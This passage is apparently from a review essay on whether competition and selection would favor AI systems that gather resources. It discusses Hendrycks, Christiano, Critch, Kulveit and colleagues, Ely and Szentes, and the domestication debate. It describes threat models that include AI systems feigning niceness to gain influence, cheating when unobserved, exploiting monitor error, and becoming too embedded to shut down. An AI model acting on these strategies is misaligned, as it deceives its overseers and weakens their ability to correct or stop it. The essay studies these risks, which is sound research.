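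The covariance doesn't show that a trait causes more copies to be made. If the 80% bots also happened to write longer log files, long log files would spread just as fast. Resource gathering could spread the same way, through a correlation with whatever does increase the number of copies, and it would stop spreading if somebody removed that correlation.

A more basic criticism comes from Nowak and Highfield, whose book calls the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. They approvingly cite a comparison with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank, replying to the book, agrees that the equation is an identity and points out that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself years earlier. He thinks it is useful because it separates the part of a change that comes from selection from everything else. He also accepts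 that it covers only a single step and can't by itself predict what happens over many rounds.

The Price equation isn't evidence that resource gathering will spread among AI systems, because it would hold equally well in a population where gathering was dying out. Hendrycks cites it as the formal justification for applying Darwinian logic to AI systems, but someone would still have to measure its terms to tell whether gathering will spread.

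### Lotka and the capture of energy

Biology has an old argument that the covariance is usually positive. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka started from Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy. He reasoned that the advantage must go to organisms that are best at capturing energy and using it to preserve their species. At first, such organisms divert energy that others would have used. If there is also energy that no organism yet uses, those that begin to use it increase the total flow through the living world, and selection preserves them too. Natural selection therefore tends to make the energy flow as large as the system's constraints allow, and this doesn't require organisms to understand what they are gathering, as with plants and sunlight.

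Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics guarantees that organisms need energy, but not that an organism with more energy will spend it on offspring. Lotka accounted for this by referring to energy that organisms direct into useful channels. In living things, energy and reproduction are closely linked. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, quote Hall's earlier explanation that an organism can divert energy to whatever need arises, so the largest accumulation allows the largest reproductive output. Software has no such built-in link between money and reproduction, so something or somebody has to turn its money into copies.

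Lotka distinguished the influences that select among types of organism from those that generate the types. Selection might favour a greater flow of energy, but evolution will go that way only if suitable organisms appear. He thought they probably would, because the variety of possible organisms is so large.

He also saw that the direction of selection depends on the energy supply. When available energy is limited, selection favors the organism that makes the most economical use of what it captures. When the supply can expand, economy still helps, but he expected the remaining competitors to be equally economical groups, with the advantage going to the one better at tapping new sources. He left the exact meaning of "compatible with the constraints" for later work.

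In the 1950s, the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton modeled the tradeoff between speed and efficiency. Hall and McWhirter describe their model as a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end, where falling rocks in one basket lift coal in the other. If the rocks are much heavier than the coal, the coal rises quickly, but each trip delivers little and most of the energy becomes heat. If the weights are nearly equal, little energy is wasted, but the coal hardly moves. By their calculation, useful power peaks when the rocks weigh about twice as much as the coal and about half the energy is lost. A population under selection for speed could therefore be quite wasteful, and it should become more efficient when supplies run short.

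*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies both parts of Lotka's argument to AI. It compares the shift from chatbots that answer at once to agents that reason at length with the evolutionary trend from bacteria that use little energy to warm-blooded animals that use a lot. It also argues that developers deploy an agent more widely if it completes tasks with fewer tokens. This is speculation by analogy, but the two opposing pressures are the ones Lotka described.

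### When selection does not favour gathering

A simple way to see what can go wrong is to break the growth advantage into parts:

s = k × g − c − d

Let g be the growth advantage gatherers would have if all their extra resources went into new copies or longer service, and let k be the fraction that actually does. Gathering slows growth by c, and people shut down gatherers at a rate d because they gather. The gatherers' net growth advantage is then s = kg − c − d. If g is 0.12, k is 0.75, c is 0.04 and d is zero, s is 0.05, and gatherers go from one in a million to half the population in 276 generations.

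If c rises above 0.09, the gatherers decline instead, much as heavy token users lost out in the market Pilgrim and colleagues simulated.

If k falls to a third, s is zero, and the gatherers' share stays the same no matter how much they gather. For the trading bots, k depended entirely on whether owners chose which bots to copy by balance or by payout.

The surplus also has to arrive soon enough to affect selection. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people with more accurate beliefs would take over the market if everyone lived forever. But people die and new ones keep arriving, so those with better judgement die before it has made them rich. Similarly, gathering that takes a year to produce a surplus gives no advantage to a system its developer replaces after six months, unless its successors inherit what it gathered.

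Punishment works through d, and its accuracy matters as much as its severity. If monitors shut down gatherers at a rate of 0.05 per generation and leave plain systems alone, the gatherers' advantage, s, falls to zero. If monitors also shut down plain systems by mistake at a rate of 0.03, s falls only to 0.03, and gatherers that start as one in a million still take over in about 460 generations.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reaches a similar result for rewards. In its model, lineages that spend effort on helping people grow more slowly in normal times, but people may restore helpful systems first after a disaster. Selection favours some helpfulness only if this protection is worth more than the protection self-directed systems would get anyway, some of which comes from human help that reaches them by mistake. A larger and more capable human population doesn't give helpful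 lineages an advantage, because all lineages share the benefit.

### When success depends on the others

So far s has been constant. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives the more general replicator equation, in which each variant's fitness is a weighted sum of the shares of all the variants, and each weight represents the effect of one variant on another. A growth advantage that depends on p can lead to quite different outcomes.

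If gatherers get in one another's way, so that s = 0.05 − 0.1 × p, they spread until they make up half the population, then stay at that share because their advantage is gone. If they instead do well only when they can trade with each other, so that s = 0.1 × p − 0.01, they decline when their share is below 10% and take over when it is above. Keeping them rare prevents their spread in this case, although rarity usually only delays it.

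A growth advantage can also disappear when there is no room left to grow. Chevin simulated a mutant that multiplied by 1.09 per generation and a normal type that multiplied by 1.08, both with the same limit of 100,000. As the population filled up, the mutant's advantage, s, fell to zero and each type's share of the population stopped changing. A variant that copies itself faster into empty servers may have no advantage once the servers are full.

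The winners need not make the population better off. Hendrycks appeals to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he states as the rate of adaptation being proportional to variation. But Baez shows that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness only in special cases, such as when each variant's fitness is constant. In other cases variation still produces change, but that change need not be an improvement.

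When systems share a pool of resources, selection can spread gathering even while it lowers the population's average growth rate. Suppose plain systems grow at 0.10 − 0.2 × p and gatherers at 0.15 − 0.2 × p, where p is the gatherers' share of the population. Both rates fall as p rises because gatherers drain the pool for everybody. Gatherers still have a constant advantage of 0.05, so they take over as fast as they would with the same advantage and no shared pool. As they do, the average growth rate falls from 0.10 when there are no gatherers to −0.05 when every system is one, and the population starts to shrink.

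### Markets that select against maximisers

Economists have studied a version of selection in which money takes the place of copies and a trader's share of total wealth takes the place of p. Because an economist's rational trader maximises expected utility, this version is a useful test of whether selection produces the kind of agent that the theorems assume. Blume and Easley survey work in which the market selects trading rules by how fast they increase a trader's share of wealth. A rational trader can lose out under this selection, because the rule that is rational for that trader can increase wealth share more slowly than a rule that makes no sense as the pursuit of any consistent goal.

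Repeated betting shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who maximises expected wealth should stake everything on every toss, because each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. But this gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, stakes only 20% of the gambler's money on each toss. A gambler who follows it grows richer by about 2% per toss in the long run, and ends up with nearly all the money if both gamblers bet on the same coin.

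This result depends on the gamblers sharing one coin. If thousands of bold gamblers each had their own coin, the winners' gains would outweigh the losers' losses, and the bold group could stay ahead for a long time. Copies of one AI model may be closer to the gamblers with the shared coin, since they are likely to make the same bet at the same time. Models of selection among AI systems have begun to account for this. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* and its companion papers build on earlier work by Brennan and Lo, in which selection favours whatever inherited behaviour makes a population grow fastest. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, this is the behaviour with the highest expected logarithm of growth, as in the Kelly rule. Such selection favours gathering resources up to a point and penalises gambling everything to get more.

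Markets do sometimes select for good judgement. Blume and Easley report that if traders can insure against every event and are equally patient, those who survive in the long run have correct beliefs. Each trader gives up wealth in futures he thinks impossible in exchange for more wealth in the futures he expects. If only one trader has the odds right, only he has wealth left in the future that happens. When traders differ in patience, a more patient one can make up for somewhat worse forecasts by saving more.

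Selection among firms may never settle on one way of doing business, because prices change when capital moves from one firm to another, and the most profitable way may change with them. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms could even drive out efficient ones. They took this as support for an old objection by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which they quote: if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should assume the selection itself and work out what follows. Likewise, anyone who predicts that AI systems will behave "as if" they wanted resources should base the prediction on a model of who copies what.

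Selection doesn't reliably produce good decision-makers either. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) considers players who inherit a rule for choosing the best reply to whatever the population did last time. They may fail to drive out players who inherit a strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what everyone else does.

### Selection and the theorems side by side

The two arguments can end in the same prediction, that AI systems will gather resources, but they assume very different things on the way.

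| | Power-seeking theorems | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the argument ranges over | Possible goals, including goals no system has | Variants that exist |
| What a system must be able to do | Choose well for its goal, or at least choose differently when its goal changes | Nothing beyond its ordinary work |
| What must be true of the setting | Some actions leave more options open than others | Gathering goes with more copies or longer service, and successors inherit it |
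| How many systems it takes | One | At least two variants, and enough copies to outlast bad luck |
| When the effect appears | At the first decision | After many rounds of copying |
| What it establishes about resources | Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents gather them | Gathering spreads if the conditions hold |

Thorstad's objection to rearranging an agent's values on paper doesn't apply to selection, because selection acts only on variants that exist. A variant that nobody has built has a share of zero, and selection can't change that. Selection also can't support a prediction about a system on its first day or about a single system that nobody copies, whereas the theorems can if their assumptions hold.

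The theorems and the Price equation are mathematics, so experiments could not refute them, but experiments could show that they don't apply to AI. The most direct evidence against applying the theorems would come from capable systems that researchers had trained towards many different goals. If these systems pursued their goals well in unfamiliar settings, yet accepted shutdown and passed up useful resources as readily as any other option, then counting possible goals would be a poor way to predict the goals that training produces. Evidence that training produces a narrow range of goals that excludes power-seeking would also count against applying the theorems.

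Evidence against selection would come from records of which systems existed in a population, what each one gathered and how many successors it left. If systems that gathered more left no more successors, or if retraining removed the habit as fast as copying spread it, the argument would fail for that population. A positive covariance between gathering and number of successors could still arise because gathering was correlated with another trait that selection favored. To rule that out, researchers could give the gathering habit to 10% of otherwise identical systems and let the copying continue. With a growth advantage of 0.05 per generation, the gatherers' share should reach about 23% after twenty generations. If it stayed near 10% in a large population, the advantage would have to be much smaller.

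Evidence against one mechanism may not be evidence against the other. Proof that no system in a population can plan ahead would rule out instrumental convergence there, but not selection. Evidence that people never copy the systems that gather the most resources would undermine the selection explanation, but a single capable planner could still gather resources.

Once gathering is common, researchers could try to tell whether it comes from reasoning or from a fixed habit by making the resources useless. Systems that gather because they have worked out that resources help should stop once they notice the change, while systems that follow a fixed habit will carry on, and the habit will fade only as other variants replace them. If gatherers start at 99% of the population and have a disadvantage of 0.05 per generation, their share will take about 92 generations to fall to half.

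## Why would competition among AI systems favour those that gather resources?

The growth equations describe how fast resource gatherers would spread if gathering led to more copies, but they give no reason to think it would. Several writers on AI risk have tried to explain why it would. They agree that competition is the cause, but disagree about what spreads and who selects it.

### Selfishness without intent

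Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whatever they intend. An AI system that takes over people's jobs can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a person is, just as male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals without understanding inheritance.

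He supports the first premise with a story about delegation. A company uses an AI system to write its advertisements and checks every one. After a year without problems, the company stops checking and asks for another campaign like the successful ones. For such open-ended tasks, the company may give the system access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. In this story, owners hand over resources to keep up with competitors, so the systems don't have to seize them.

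Hendrycks also expects successful systems to gather resources for themselves. A system with more money and influence can do more of what its creator wants, so more people will adopt it. It can also use its influence to persuade or pressure people into keeping it. Being hard to switch off also helps a system stay in use, because a firm is more likely to keep an assistant that runs half its daily operations than one it could remove in a minute.

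Hendrycks argues that competition favours systems with weaker side-constraints, the rules that limit how a system may pursue its task. In his example, one company tells its system never to break the law, and a less responsible rival tells its system not to get caught. The rival's system may rarely break the law, but it can do so whenever that would help it and nobody would notice. Hendrycks expects it to do better because it has every option the law-abiding system has, plus some others.

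Suppose two systems each make $100,000 a year lawfully and get ten chances to make an extra $1,000 by breaking a rule. The law-abiding system turns them all down. The other takes the six that it thinks nobody will notice and ends the year with $106,000. If it is wrong about one of them and the firm has to pay a $10,000 fine, it ends with $96,000, less than its law-abiding competitor. So the extra options help a system only if it can judge when to use them, or if it cheats out of a fixed habit that happens to go unnoticed.

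Hendrycks thinks selection leads AI systems to share whatever traits help them spread, and that it doesn't reward gathering resources without limit. He calls this "fitness convergence", in contrast to instrumental convergence. A system that hoards everything may spread less than one that uses its resources to create other capable systems. He notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. He also thinks an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession.

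Evolution has also produced generosity. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to group members that have failed to find any. Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might similarly evolve to help people, and he thinks the usual explanations of altruism work against us. Animals help others that can repay them, but people would have little to offer a far more capable system. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems resemble each other much more than they resemble people. Groups whose members cooperate can beat other groups, but a group of AI systems and people would lose to a group of AI systems alone if the people added nothing. These arguments mostly concern a time when AI systems no longer need us, and they give much less reason to expect selfishness while people still have something to trade.

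Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It doesn't show that systems which gather more resources are copied more, and the argument depends on that claim.

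### Why a few safe systems would not be enough

Hendrycks argues that if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Suppose five developers run equal numbers of systems, and four of them make their systems safe. If the fifth developer's systems have a growth advantage of 0.05 per generation, then under the growth equations they will rise from a fifth of the population to half in about 28 generations. Persuading four of the five developers to make their systems safe would therefore only delay the spread of the fifth developer's systems.

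This calculation assumes that safety slows growth. If safety took no extra resources and customers liked the safe systems just as much, the fifth developer's share would stay at a fifth. If customers preferred the safe systems, that share would shrink. Hendrycks argues that customers' and developers' choices offer little protection because competition dictates most of them. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial selection from natural selection. Critics disagree, and *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals.

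Hendrycks says that selection is assured once Lewontin's conditions are met, leaving only its intensity in question. He expects intense selection if AI systems adapt quickly, come in many varieties and face fierce economic or international competition. But the whole dispute could depend on intensity. Even a growth advantage of 0.0005 would count as selection, and the fifth developer would then need about 2,800 generations to reach a half share.

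### Patterns that learn to look harmless

In Hendrycks's account, the systems that spread need not want anything, but in the second part of *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes systems that seek influence. Once training produces systems that understand the world, some of them may have influence as a goal. These would also score well in training, because doing so is a good way to gain influence later.

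Influence here means more than persuasion. A reader of Christiano's post complained that a Vox article had taken the word to mean influence over people, when the post was about systems that try to increase their power and numbers.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. This is close to the argument from counting possible goals that Thorstad disputes. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano responds that a later system may still grasp its intended goal imperfectly, and a slight increase in influence-seeking could then improve its score as much as a slightly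 better grasp of the goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

If resource seeking does appear, developers may find it very hard to remove. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. A careless test could make the problem worse by rewarding the systems that are best at passing it. To suppress such systems, people need a knowledge advantage over them. If the systems reason better than people, the monitors must be AI systems too, and the same pressure applies to them.

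At first, influence-seeking systems would gain resources by being useful. They might make money for their owners or give sensible advice so that more people consult them. They would have a reason to stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack. Even without a visible disaster, generals might one day give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

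Christiano's argument combines selection with instrumental convergence. Systems are found and promoted through training, or by engineers improving an automated company, and they work out for themselves that influence is useful. If no system ever planned in this way, his argument would be much weaker, but Hendrycks's would still apply to systems with selfish habits.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, looks for the cause outside any particular system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to run the same way whichever agents carry them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there.

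His main example is a story about a "production web". Technology companies start selling software that can manage a firm's staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without anything from outside. They replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. People enjoy plenty of very cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the firms do any harm. By the time everyone realises that the firms are not working for humanity's long-term survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines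 don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with different agents taking the steps, and every version ends the same way. In one, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance.

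Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects changes in temperature. Suppose one firm in the web keeps its human managers and turns down deals that would harm people. Its customers and suppliers can take their business to faster firms, which grow while it shrinks. The web ends up about as automated as before, with a different firm doing the work. Shutting down that firm, or perfectly aligning its AI with its owners' wishes, would leave other firms the same opportunity to take over the work. Critch adds that it can be easier to change a whole group's plans than one member's. For example, a walker who won't leave the group may agree to a different restaurant if everyone else does.

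He still thinks individual systems' goals matter. If every agent strongly preferred not to harm humanity, the process could stop, and he thinks that giving agents such preferences and reducing competitive pressure are both arguably necessary. The argument that one firm's restraint achieves nothing holds only if the restrained firm loses ground to its rivals. Critch and Christiano later disagreed about whether it could keep up simply by saving as much as they do.

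The production web is a story rather than a forecast. Critch suggests that readers who find it easy to imagine do so because the market forces behind it are realistic. That is weak evidence, since people can easily imagine many things that never happen. Some of his processes also involve no selection, meaning that nothing in them spreads by out-competing anything else. In one example, two countries automatically retaliate against any attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone.

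### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole economies, states and cultures. These serve people's interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The paper argues that a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions can't function without people. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A company has to please consumers because they have money, and most of them have money because other companies need their work.

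If AI systems did the work, much of this dependence would disappear. States that live off oil rather than taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and something similar could happen here. Cultures have also depended on people. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that badly damaged the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit.

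Competition pushes companies and countries alike to reduce human involvement. A company that insists on close human oversight may become too slow to compete, and a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI. Those that give up human involvement will probably displace those that resist. One institution may also fail to make up for changes in another. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, it protects people's incomes, but people then depend on government payments while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

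Competition could lead the economy as a whole to direct more resources to AI, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Businesses that run on AI could bid for more and more land, energy and raw materials. If they made more money from these resources than businesses serving people did, markets would move the resources to them. People might then struggle to afford necessities while GDP grew rapidly. Owning the companies might not keep people in control. Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

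*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) had earlier described this kind of selection among firms. It assumes that markets favour firms that grow and retain more of their earnings, whatever goals programmers give the firms' AI systems. Retained earnings are what a firm has left after wages, payments to investors, taxes and the wear on its equipment. Apart from the wear, these are the main ways a firm's money reaches people. As with the trading bots, selection for retained earnings therefore favours firms that pay out less.

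The scenario depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenario also depends on AI replacing people rather than making them more productive, as most earlier technology did.

### Four accounts compared

| | What spreads | Who or what selects | Does any system need bad motives? |
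|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI systems with selfish traits | Companies and governments under competition, and later AI systems that design others | No, though he thinks selfish intent would make the danger worse |
| Christiano | Ways of thinking that aim at influence | Training, engineers and anyone who gives more responsibility to systems that seem to work well | Yes, in that the systems want influence and behave well only while it serves them |
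| Critch | Faster and more automated ways of producing things | Competition among firms and among countries | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions and practices that rely less on people | Markets, rivalry between states, and the people and AI systems that pass on culture | No |

These differences affect what would count as evidence. If researchers caught a system behaving well only to gain influence, that would support Christiano's argument but be little evidence for or against the production web. If firms that kept people in charge grew as fast as their rivals, that would undermine the arguments of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, but it would not show that training never produces influence-seekers.

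### Cowen asks for a model

All four accounts rely on verbal argument. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked why, if the future of the world was at stake, Hendrycks had not built a formal model, as biologists and economists routinely do.

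Cowen raised two points. First, people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please us, at least for a while. Some people might want ruthless systems, but Cowen pointed out that most of us don't try to hire ruthless employees. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts, as they do human workers. In the simplest case, the owner charges the worker a fixed fee and lets the worker keep whatever the work earns beyond that. A worker who doesn't mind risk then has every reason to do the job as well as possible.

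*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) addresses part of this question with a model economy in which firms buy machines and choose how much electricity to give them. Each machine uses the first part of its output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. Every machine wears out after one round, so the ideal machine makes exactly one copy, and one that makes 1.01 copies is slightly self-promoting.

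If buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed, market prices can keep the self-promoting ones out, because their price can fall to zero and no firm then finds it worth paying to run them. If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine gets the same electricity and the self-promoting ones spread. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make nothing but machines. Ely and Szentes proved that this is also the only stable outcome when buyers can see how many copies each machine has made, if what they see contains any random error, however small.

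This happens because a slightly self-promoting machine is hard to catch. Suppose measurement errors range from −0.1 to 0.1, and their likelihood falls steadily from a peak at 0 to nothing at either end. An ideal machine, which makes one copy, could produce any reading up to 1.1, so buyers can be sure that a machine making 1.01 copies is not ideal only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever they catch it, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies on average and so outgrows the ideal machine.

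The result depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that errors have a continuous density, which makes errors near the maximum very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4% each generation.

The model also leaves out how long the takeover would take. With the rarer large errors and the same strict buyers, a slightly self-promoting machine's advantage is at most about half the square of the largest error. When the largest error is 0.1, such machines need about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to half the population. Cutting the largest error to 0.01 raises this to about 276,000. Better monitoring could therefore delay the efficient economy's collapse for a very long time, but in this model it can't make that economy stable.

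Cowen welcomed an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested changes that might alter the result. Rising costs could make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves, whereas in the model doubling all inputs doubles output. Machines might also multiply at the expense of other machines rather than people. In his reading of the draft, people could respond to a self-promoting machine only by destroying it if they detected it, so he still wanted the model to include richer contracts.

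Several models from 2026 address his first request. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users choose AI assistants by imitating peers who are doing better. Users can learn which model a peer uses, what general attitude the peer asked it to take and how satisfied the peer is, but not the assistant's strategy. The users do the selecting, as Cowen wanted, but they select on results rather than on how the assistant got them.

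In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, people also allocate the resources, but if deceiving them adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. So AI could evolve both to please us, as Cowen expected, and to mislead us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people also judge which systems are self-directed and reduce the number of successors those systems can leave. Without disasters or rewards, selection favours whichever type of system grows fastest after this penalty.

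In the simulations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), better detection of misaligned values reduced deceptive beliefs but also reduced fitness, so a developer who used detection alone could lose to competitors. A combined approach, which included tests that changed as the systems did, reduced deception without a significant loss of fitness. Without such measures, stronger selection slightly lowered the models' average true value once new variants could appear, from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection.

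Cowen's second request has received less attention. The rewards for helpful lineages in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* come closest to meeting it, but they affect which lineages survive rather than what any system decides. A contract motivates a worker who can foresee the payment and change its behaviour to earn it. A contract might work on the influence-seekers Christiano describes, as long as they gained more by keeping it than by breaking it. It would have no effect on a trading bot with a fixed reinvestment rate, unless the owners chose which bots to copy by how well they had met the contract's terms.

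## Are AI systems bred by people or selected by an open environment?

Cowen expected AI systems to evolve to please us, since people decide which ones to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the same idea into a reply to Hendrycks. They grant that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, but point out that domestic dogs do too. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies, so aggression lowered a dog's fitness and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument depends on a change of meaning, because he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then predicts selfish AI from what selection does to animals that nobody breeds.

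Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most choose their own mates. Domesticated animals that escape and start breeding on their own have "gone feral". Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by the reproduction test, because GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other language models. They warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

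### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith that rates how Darwinian a population's evolution is on several scales. These include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply at different rates but never mutate.

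To Boudry and Friederich, AI development looks like a marginal case of Darwinian evolution for several reasons. Companies copy ideas from each other, so lines of descent mix. Engineers also redesign systems in large leaps. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which changes to try and which results to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters most.

Borrowing ideas gives little reassurance by itself. Bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance from very different lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that AI systems could acquire useful code in a similar way. A habit of gathering resources could then spread faster than any one lineage grows. Most of the case for expecting docile AI therefore rests on foresight, and human selectors don't always have much of it. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a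 result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and can change a trait over centuries without intending to.

### What developers select

In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler points out that evolution tests whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so every ability animals have evolved had to be compatible with staying alive. AI developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets by how well the resulting system does its tasks, not by whether the system itself survives. Many AI products are also loose assemblies of models that start up for one job and then stop, which leaves no lasting individual for selection to preserve.

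This describes well how developers improve a model, but it covers less of what happens to finished systems. The trading bots had no drive to survive either, but their owners selected them as whole programs. Drexler allows for such cases in a footnote that lists profit maximisation by AI or corporate entities among the ways goal-directed behaviour could arise. He calls these risks contingent, because they come from particular conditions and design choices that people can change.

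*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* contrasts a thirsty animal, which goes looking for water, with a language model, which just stops when its data centre loses power, leaving staff to restore the supply. The paper predicts that selection by users will make AI slavishly agreeable, and describes flattery as a real danger for users with unhealthy beliefs. It cites Boudry and Friederich for the claim that nothing in AI's selection pressures would produce a desire for power, so the paper is not independent evidence for it.

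### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry are more worried. In April 2026 they published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment that no human controls.

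One of Müller and colleagues' ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody gave the programs a task, but parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra ran in a sealed environment, but Müller and colleagues think some current AI research is moving closer to this kind of ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result.

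Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this machine still has breeders, since its researchers chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Quillette published a version of his essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and the *Proceedings* published his condensed version as a letter in July, with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

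### Many breeders with different aims

Müller and colleagues objected that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Selection also continues after release. The developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

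Boudry answered that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs through separate and often unconscious decisions. He thinks the breeders' varied aims make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeders took their dogs in many directions. An AI system bred to be addictive would, in his view, be like a cigarette, whose harm comes from the maker's desire for profit rather than from blind evolution. The July reply did not return to this point.

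Having many breeders protects against convergence only on traits where they want different things. Dog breeders wanted different sizes, coats and speeds, but nearly all wanted a dog that tolerated people, and nearly every breed does. A bank, a supermarket and an army have little in common, but each might find that an AI system works better with more computing power and wider access. Their choices would then all favour systems that get more of both. This would be a kind of instrumental convergence among the buyers, and it would not require the systems to reason about resources.

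### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders mostly changed traits that do not help an animal escape, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. A figure from their paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows human control holding steady over bred animals and eroding over AI.

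Boudry replied that more ability does not give an AI system a wish to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

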